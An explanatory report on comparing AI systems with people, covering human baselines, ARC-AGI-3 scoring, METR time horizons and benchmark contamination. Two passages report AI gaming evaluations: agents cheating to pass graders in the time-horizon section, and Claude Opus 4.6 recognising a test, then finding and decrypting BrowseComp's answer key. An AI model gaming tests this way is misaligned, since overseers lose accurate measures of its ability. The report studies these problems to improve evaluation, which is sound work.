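*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with human performance. The framework divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities. One of these, executive functions, includes planning, suppressing unsuitable responses and switching between ways of thinking. The tests should use several formats, with questions the systems have not seen.

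The human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and systems should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Researchers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that did better than 730 of 1,000 people would be at about the 73rd percentile.

A percentile is more informative than an average or a best score because it uses everyone's results. It also depends less on one person than the best score does. Percentiles near the top are still uncertain, because in a sample of 1,000, only about ten people determine where the 99th percentile lies.

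A broad sample of adults is a less helpful comparison for specialist work. Most adults can't program, so an agent could outperform 95% of them at repairing software and still be worse than any professional. Burnell and colleagues consider trials of the actual work essential before anyone deploys a system. They see their tests of separate abilities as a way to explain the system's failures, not as a replacement for those trials.

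Their framework also leaves open what should count as the agent. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and users get the whole system. They concede that the same model will then seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Researchers usually restrict tools when they test people, so giving people and agents equal access to tools would depart from normal practice in psychology.

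The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and contains no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient for comparing agents with human performance and are working with academics on new ones.

### How well published comparisons meet the standards

Only about a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review had a human baseline. That share doesn't show how good the baselines were, because a paper counts as having one even if only a few people took part.

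In the most detailed audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports that developers published in spring 2025 with STREAM's 23 criteria. Judged generously, by the best result in any report for each criterion, developers fully met eight criteria and partly met another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven.

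Individual tests scored lower. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 5 of 19.

The Gemini report gave no human expert scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

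A human baseline can mislead when the model and the humans take different versions of a test. In one of those six comparisons, the Virology Capabilities Test, the model had to pick a single correct answer, while the human experts had taken a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out this mismatch. Some or all of the model's apparent advantage could come from the easier format.

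The choice of format can also hide differences between models. On the single-answer version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Comparing o3's 59% with experts' results on the harder version would therefore overstate o3's performance relative to experts by an unknown amount.

Three reports are too few to show how often developers meet the STREAM standard. The developers also wrote them before STREAM existed, and the auditors helped to create it. But the auditors invited the companies to dispute their judgements, and two analysts independently assessed most tests.

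An academic finding that people outperform "AI" may also be out of date by the time it is published, although a well-designed human baseline can stay useful for years. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, examines whether researchers tested older or weaker models than those available and whether they reported the settings. It also draws on Wei and colleagues to judge whether the human comparators are adequate.

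### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, compares agents and people on the same interactive tasks. People can solve all of them. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This is closer to an agent's work than ARC-AGI-2, which gives all the information at the start.

The score depends on how efficiently the agent solves each level as well as on whether it succeeds. Under the rule at launch, the score for a completed level was

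(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by the second-best person on a first attempt. The agent could not gain more than full marks by beating that person. Suppose h is 20. An agent that also takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%.

The scoring rule discourages agents from winning by trying everything. In a game with few possible moves, an agent could find the solution this way without understanding the game, but it would waste many actions and score close to zero. Efficient play is therefore better evidence of planning than success alone, although an agent can also waste actions because it is slow to discover the game's rules.

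One objection is that the human standard is unusually high, since a person who solved every level with 50% more actions than the second-best player would score 44%. The claim that people solve 100% of the environments refers to completing them, so a typical person might still score below 100% under this rule. To compare an agent with ordinary players, researchers would have to score those players the same way.

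The squared ratio also makes partial scores hard to interpret. An agent could score 62.7% by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the human reference, which would make it almost as good as a very strong player. It could also get that score by playing 62.7% of equally weighted levels perfectly and failing the rest. The number of completed levels would distinguish the two cases.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's benchmark with the Standard harness. This was rapid progress, since the best model had scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

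ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score because it comes from a harness that is not specific to one provider, which makes it the better score for comparing Astra with other models. The argument for using the 99.9% score is that customers buy a model together with its software, and that people also rely on memory to play these games. An agent that loses track of earlier moves because of a crude harness has a handicap that human players don't.

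Whether this argument holds depends on how broadly the better harness helps. If its memory features work equally well for booking flights and repairing software, they are part of the agent's ability, but if they particularly suit this kind of game, the 99.9% overstates what the agent could do elsewhere. Either way, the harness accounts for a 37-point difference, so a claim that Astra is below or at human level on ARC-AGI-3 needs to specify which harness Astra used.

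Action counts also leave out the time and cost of choosing each action. An agent can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move with no penalty to its score. A person could also think for ten minutes before a move without penalty, but few players would. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting response speed in addition to accuracy, and it would be useful to report speed alongside action counts too.

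### Measuring agents by human working time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, rather than comparing human and agent scores. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a 50% success rate. This length refers to human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

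The estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Software chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

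For an agent with a time horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, the curve gives these values:

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The time horizon puts short and long tasks on one scale, so researchers can use it to compare models with very different abilities. It also doesn't saturate at 100% as an ordinary score does. But measuring it requires tasks long enough that the agent often fails. METR found in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

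A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is 15 minutes in the example. An agent with the same one-hour 50% horizon but a β of 2 would complete 94% of 15-minute tasks, so a user with many short tasks should prefer it. Neither horizon shows whether an agent would succeed on the same task every time.

The scale is least reliable for long tasks, because few of them have measured human times. Paying skilled people to work for days is expensive, so most of the other times are estimates. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the rate of progress would stay the same. Errors in only the long tasks' times would mainly affect the newest models and distort the trend.

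Measured times are also biased. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, describes a typical way of collecting human times. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and recorded 733 attempts at problems from 12 groups of benchmarks. Participants solved 495 (67.5%), and only these correct attempts counted towards the human times.

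Leaving out failed attempts makes sense, since someone who gives up after five minutes has not shown that the problem takes five minutes. It can also make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two thirds of participants solve a problem in an average of one hour, and the rest fail but would have needed three hours. The recorded time is one hour, while the average for all participants would have been one hour and 40 minutes.

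An agent with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a successful person an hour. People may fail some of those tasks too, and in *Think Fast* they failed on about a third of their attempts overall. A time horizon therefore isn't the point at which agents and people are equal. To find out who is better at one-hour tasks, researchers would have to compare success rates on the same tasks, with a similar time limit for everyone.

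The comparison also depends on how familiar the people are with the work. An experienced employee can often fix a fault quickly because they know where to look, whereas an outsider first has to learn how the software works. An agent that matches the outsider's time horizon may still be less useful than the employee. But an agent also starts without that knowledge, so the outsider may be the fairer comparison if the aim is to measure ability rather than the value of experience.

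A task that takes people a long time does not always require much planning. A person may need four hours to read documents that a model can read in seconds, or to make the same simple change in hundreds of files. Longer tasks usually give an agent more chances to make and repair mistakes, so completing them is some evidence of persistence. To use such results as evidence of planning, researchers would need to separate tasks that require difficult choices from those that are merely long.

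Cheating is another problem, because an agent may pass the grader without doing the task. METR reported three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each of three ways of treating cheating. It did not consider its June 2026 figures robust.

An invented example shows why the treatment matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks. It solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. For β equal to 1, these are the success rates and the horizons they would imply:

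| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | 6.7 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 9.3 hours |

Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures gives the best estimate of how often it does the work as intended. But this may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks if no shortcut had been available. Leaving the runs out means assuming that it would have succeeded on them as often as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures the agent's ability to satisfy the grader, but an employer would not consider the work finished if a person had done the same.

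## Contamination of BIG-bench and of agent benchmarks

A model may outscore people because it has been exposed to test items or their answers before or during the test, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Agent benchmarks have the same problem, and an agent with web access may also find the answers during the test.

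### Four kinds of exposure

| Kind of exposure | Example | Tests at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Items with answers in the training data | The training text includes a BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) file with its answer key | Static and agent tests |
| Items without answers | The training text includes the bug report from a software task but not the fix | Static and agent tests |
| Practice on near-copies | The developer trains the model on reworded test questions | Static and agent tests |
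| Answers found during the test | A web search returns a page that lists the answers | Tests that allow searching, mostly agent tests |

Contamination distorts scores most when the training data includes benchmark items with their answers, because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. A question without its answer helps the model less, but related documents can supply the missing information. For example, if the training data includes a bug report and the release notes for the next version, the notes may describe the fix.

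Training on questions similar to the test's is harder to judge. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set, but not the test questions, in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the test, and OpenAI advises readers to treat this result as something between a first encounter with the benchmark and full training for it. The added data may have made GPT-4 better at school arithmetic, but it also makes the score weaker evidence of general reasoning and makes comparison with a model that had no such training unfair. Models could be trained for BBH in the same way, since a simple program can generate any number of problems like its ones about shuffled objects.

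### How much exposure can change a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of the items. It gets a share q of those right and a share p of the others. Its score is

cq + (1 − c)p.

If 30% of items are exposed and a model solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest, it would score 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%, which is 10.5 points higher than the 60% it would have scored without exposure. On BBH, where the average human rater scored 67.7%, the model would go from about eight points below the average rater to about three points above.

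The gain is c(q − p), so it depends on how well the model would have done without the exposure. A model that solves 90% of unseen items gains 1.5 points from the same exposure, and its lead over the weaker model shrinks from 30 points to 21. With 1% of items exposed, the weaker model gains about a third of a point.

### BIG-bench's canary string

The marker in BIG-bench's task files is a sequence of random characters called a canary string. The benchmark's creators wanted any text discussing the tasks to include it too, so that developers could filter out those documents as well. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* explains that outsiders can also use the string to test a finished model. A model is extremely unlikely to produce the right characters by chance, so one that can reproduce them was almost certainly trained on text that contains them.

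The precaution failed with GPT-4. When OpenAI checked the training data, it found portions of BIG-bench and left the benchmark out of GPT-4's published results. OpenAI reported this in a footnote, without naming the tasks or giving the amount of text. The footnote is still better evidence than any outside test, because OpenAI could look at the data directly.

Outside tests also suggest contamination. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post relaying someone else's results, reports that the GPT-4 base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. It also reports that the GPT-4 base model recalled large portions of the code for some of the 19 tasks tested, including Convince Me and a simple arithmetic task.

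Newer models can reproduce the string too. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro does so reliably, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it.

A model that reproduces the BIG-bench string must have trained on at least one document containing it, so its developer did not filter out every such document. That doesn't prove the model saw any test items, because the string also appears in other benchmarks' markers and in blog posts about evaluation. GPT-4's recall of task code is more serious because it involves the benchmark's content, but it doesn't establish that the model knew the answers or scored higher because of them.

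A model's failure to reproduce the string is also weak evidence that it was not trained on the questions. The string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the data may have included a page that had the questions but not the string.

Google filters out benchmarks by searching for their text, not for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this method is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google did not think to include. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, since the method can also catch questions quoted without the string, but would prefer to use both methods.

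### Searching the training data

A developer can check for contamination by comparing test items with the training text. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both, took three random 50-character strings from each test item and searched the training text for them. It marked an item as contaminated if any of the three strings matched.

Such a search misses reworded items and can flag harmless matches. In a word-unscrambling test, the check in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, flagged trivial cases such as "kayak", which reads the same backwards. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 ignored the answers, so a reading passage on an ordinary web page could count as contamination even if the exam question about it was not there.

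*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the developers accidentally trained the model on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Their software chose data by its label, and the website that hosts GPQA labels its only set, an evaluation set, "train" by default.

The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout this phase of training but missed the problem because the gains looked like ordinary progress. They learned of it only when outsiders inspected the training data. They now check each dataset against its original publication and search the final training text for overlaps with their tests. Outsiders could not have found the mistake this way if the training data had been secret.

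### Detection without the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outside researchers have to rely on a model's behaviour. The main methods all make mistakes:

| Method | Sign of exposure | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | The model finds the test items unusually predictable | It confuses familiar topics and styles with familiar items |
| Order of examples | The model finds the published order more probable than shuffled orders | It misses items the model saw singly, reworded or in another order |
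| Rewording | Accuracy falls when the wording changes | The new wording may be harder or change how the test works |
| Fresh replacement items | Accuracy is lower on new items of the same kind | The new items may be harder, and small samples are noisy |
| Probes of internal states | A classifier can tell test items from unseen ones by the model's internal activity | It may detect differences in topic or style, and it can miss known exposure |

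The order test, which has the clearest logic, compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark file's items in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to them in random orders. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor it than any other. With 99 random orders for comparison, such a model has a 1 in 100 chance of rating the published order most probable. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes this as the most statistically careful of the methods that do not need the training data. But a positive result applies to the file as a whole and can't identify which items the model has memorized.

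Methods based on the probability of the text perform close to chance when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source, according to Braun. They can seem to work when researchers compare older texts with newer ones, but a classifier that does not use the model can also separate those two groups by their topics and style.

The detectors can also give conflicting results. OpenAI used a text search to estimate that about 1% of GSM8K's test items were in GPT-4's training data. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) reports a detector that flagged 64% of the 50 GSM8K items it checked on GPT-4. Neither figure can be taken as the true rate, because the text search may have missed reworded items, and the detector may have flagged test questions because they resemble the GSM8K training problems that OpenAI had deliberately included.

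New test items remove the need to guess which items were in a model's training data. GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K, matches the original on how many people solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. If a model does much worse on the new problems, training on the original ones is a likely reason. The sample has to be large, though. If a model scores about 60% on a BBH task with 250 questions, its score on a replacement set of the same size could differ by up to nine points by chance.

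Researchers can also use release dates to test for contamination, since a model can't have trained on a problem that did not yet exist. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* does this with Codeforces and Project Euler, two collections of programming and mathematics problems. The success of GPT models depended on when a problem came out and how often it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Newer problems could be harder, but that alone would not explain the link with GitHub.

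*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 Codeforces problems it was tested on and none of the more recent ones. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on recent contests and found no overlap with the training data, and the model ranked below the 5th percentile.

Probes of internal states are the least proven method. A researcher records a model's internal activity as it reads test items and other items, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Braun discusses an earlier probe that its developers tested on models other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Guessing would rate a seen item above an unseen one 50% of the time. The probe did so 54% of the time when the seen item had appeared once in training and 52% when it had appeared twice.

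Braun designed a stricter probe that tries to correct for differences in the text itself. One of its results looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but including the uncertainty in that correction raised the p-value to 0.0745. The probe also failed to detect contamination in the deliberately contaminated models, so a negative result doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

### LeakScale's experiment

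Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had seen an item, not how much this raised its score. To measure the effect directly, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) deliberately exposed models to answers.

Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task is missing one value, which the model has to choose from four options. A code attached to the task determines the right option, but the pairing of codes and values is secret and cannot be worked out from the task. A model that has not seen the pairing can only guess, so it should score 25%.

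Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights) for each model and type of task, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not. Both sets of scores cover the same tasks, so the exposed tasks can't be easier than the unexposed ones.

Each exposed answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. The two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, attempted every task 16 times in each condition. Singh also tested a reworded version of every task and a version with new names for its tables, columns or data fields.

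| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

None of the 12 gains is likely to be due to chance, so the experiment is good evidence that exposure can raise scores, but weaker evidence of how much it raises them on a real benchmark.

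After correcting for guessing, the exposed models had memorized only about 4% to 14% of the answers they were trained on, possibly in part because Singh seems to have applied the adapters at reduced strength, with scales of 0.28 to 0.44. Different settings could have produced much larger or smaller gains. Ability also doesn't help on these tasks, whereas a model could solve many of the exposed BBH items without having seen them, so exposure would not raise its score on those.

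The gains after rewording also call for caution because all three versions of a task have the same code. A model that had memorised the code and its value could ignore the rest of the wording. A reworded BBH question has no such code. Singh acknowledges that the experiment measures a controlled form of exposure after initial training, not the effect of test items scattered across the web.

### Studies that find small effects

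Several studies of real benchmarks find that contamination has little or no effect on scores. OpenAI found that 25% of HumanEval, a programming test, overlapped with GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole test and 65.6% on the part without overlap, which implies about 71% on the overlapping items. If exposure explains the difference, it added only 1.4 points to the total score.

When OpenAI removed questions that overlapped with GPT-4's training data, the model's scores on professional and academic exams were about as likely to rise as to fall. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 64% of the overlapping multiple-choice questions correctly and 84% of the others. Exposure is unlikely to have made it worse, so the overlapping questions were probably harder or of a different type. Such differences could just as easily hide a real benefit from exposure.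 LeakScale avoids this problem by comparing each task with itself.

In WinoGrande, a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the sentences so that the blank came last. Every model did worse on the reworded sentences. LLaMA 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. The models may have memorised the original sentences, but Pythia 12B fell from 63% to 52% even though its training data contained none of them. Moving the blank also changed the scoring, which may explain some of the drop.

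Gevers and colleagues then looked at LLaMA 1, whose training data contained 22 of the 1,267 sentences. Its four versions did not do significantly better on these sentences, with p-values from 0.054 to 0.267. They conclude that memorisation had a minimal effect. That must be right for the overall score, because the 22 sentences are only 1.7% of the test, and even a 30-point gain on them would raise the overall score by only about half a point.

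The study can't rule out a sizeable effect on the exposed sentences themselves. There were only 22 of them, so a gain would have to reach roughly 16 points to be statistically significant, which is more than any gain in LeakScale. The p-values also suggest that all four versions did slightly better on the exposed sentences, but the four results count as one piece of evidence because the sentences were the same each time.

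The two sets of results are therefore compatible. LLaMA 1 was trained on each of those sentences once, while Singh's adapters were trained on each answer 64 times. Text searches also miss some reworded items, which stay in the "clean" group and make the measured difference smaller. If BBH questions appeared in a model's training data a few times by chance, they would hardly affect its score, but repeated training on the BBH files could account for a lead of several points.

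### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can affect an agent benchmark. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, and each is based on a fault that the project's developers have already repaired. As in SWE-bench Pro, the agent's code has to pass hidden tests. Three experts independently checked each of the 1,699 candidate tasks from which the 500 were chosen.

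By February 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task asked for better handling of type hints, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. In one of these, the original repair fixed three problems, but the description given to the agent covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

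About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If an agent could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best agents would already have been close to it.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software, so the model had apparently learned about the later version in training. Contamination helps an agent more when tests are faulty, because an agent that remembers the real repair can pass tests it would fail if it worked from the description alone.

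OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 prompted the model for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had access to the real repair, a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

All three models could recall at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

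OpenAI concludes that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks, and it has stopped reporting them. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not what share each model remembered or how many points this added. A model that recalls a repair after 15 turns of questioning might not use it in a normal attempt. GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks is better evidence that exposure affected the score, although the model may have guessed some of the required details.

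Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Questioning by GPT-5 revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI then recommended as a replacement.

Tasks whose answers can't be found are useful for detecting contamination, because an agent that gives the right answer must have remembered it. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Claude 3.5 solved some broken capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Researchers could break a few published tasks on purpose and count how many an agent still answers correctly.

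### Answers found during a test

An agent can also first encounter the answers during the test. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure information on the web, so testers can't simply turn off web search. Its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub pages, where an agent may find them.

*LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), which reprints an account by Anthropic, describes two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

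Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. They matter for planning tests because finding and decrypting an answer key may take considerable planning, though not the kind the test was meant to measure. A grader that checks only the final answer would count the stolen answer as an ordinary success.

Testers can check for this kind of exposure by recording every search the agent runs and every page it opens, and can then discard or rerun the attempts in which it found the answers. They can't do this for material the model read during training.

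### Private, renewed and generated tests

Developers of new benchmarks have three main ways to limit exposure, each with its own costs.

| Approach | Main benefit | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | Models can't train on them from the web | Outsiders can't check them for errors, and running the test may reveal them |
| Renew the items | New items appear after the model's training ends | Someone has to write and check them, and scores from different editions may not be comparable |
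| Generate the items | A program can make a new set for every test | It works only for tasks that a program can create and grade, and developers can practise on similar items |

Private tests of realistic work are expensive. Professionals write GDPval's tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, and OpenAI describes the benchmark as resource-intensive. Keeping tests private also prevents outside audits, which have found many faults in public benchmarks.

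Keeping only the answers private may not be enough to prevent contamination. The answers to WinoGrande's test set are private, so researchers often report scores on the validation set, which has public answers. Withholding the test answers does little to protect those scores.

A private test can also leak when someone runs it, because the questions have to be sent to the model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Cryptography is meant to keep the questions from being used to improve later models. If this works, it would remove an important weakness of private tests, but the trial covers only one small model.

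LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent questions. They are better for comparing current models than for tracking long-term trends, because a new edition may be easier or harder than the last. Each edition also needs its own human baseline. If each baseline cost $24,000, as in McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, four editions a year would cost $96,000 for the human results alone.

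Generated tests, like the one Corrêa and colleagues used, are the most practical option for formal planning problems. Generation would also work for BBH's navigation and Boolean tasks, but a program can't easily write new sarcastic remarks with a reliable answer key. New items also don't prevent a developer from training a model on the same type of problem. If a model had trained on a million Blocksworld problems, a high score on new ones would reveal little about how it plans elsewhere.

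### Unequal exposure of people and models

Contamination tends to raise the model's score and leave the human score unchanged, which makes models look better relative to people than they are. Human raters have seldom seen the test items. BIG-bench's raters could search the internet, but few would have studied the answer files before taking part.

Practice on similar questions biases some comparisons between models and people less than others. People who take the LSAT usually work through past exams first, so a model that has seen similar questions does not have an unusual advantage. Such a model does have an advantage over an ordinary rater who is seeing a BBH task for the first time.

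On agent tasks, people and models can differ even more in their prior exposure to the material. An outsider repairing software starts with no knowledge of the project, while a model may have been trained on later versions that include the repair. The closest human comparison would be a maintainer who remembers fixing the fault, and that person's success would reveal little about how well they could repair unfamiliar software.
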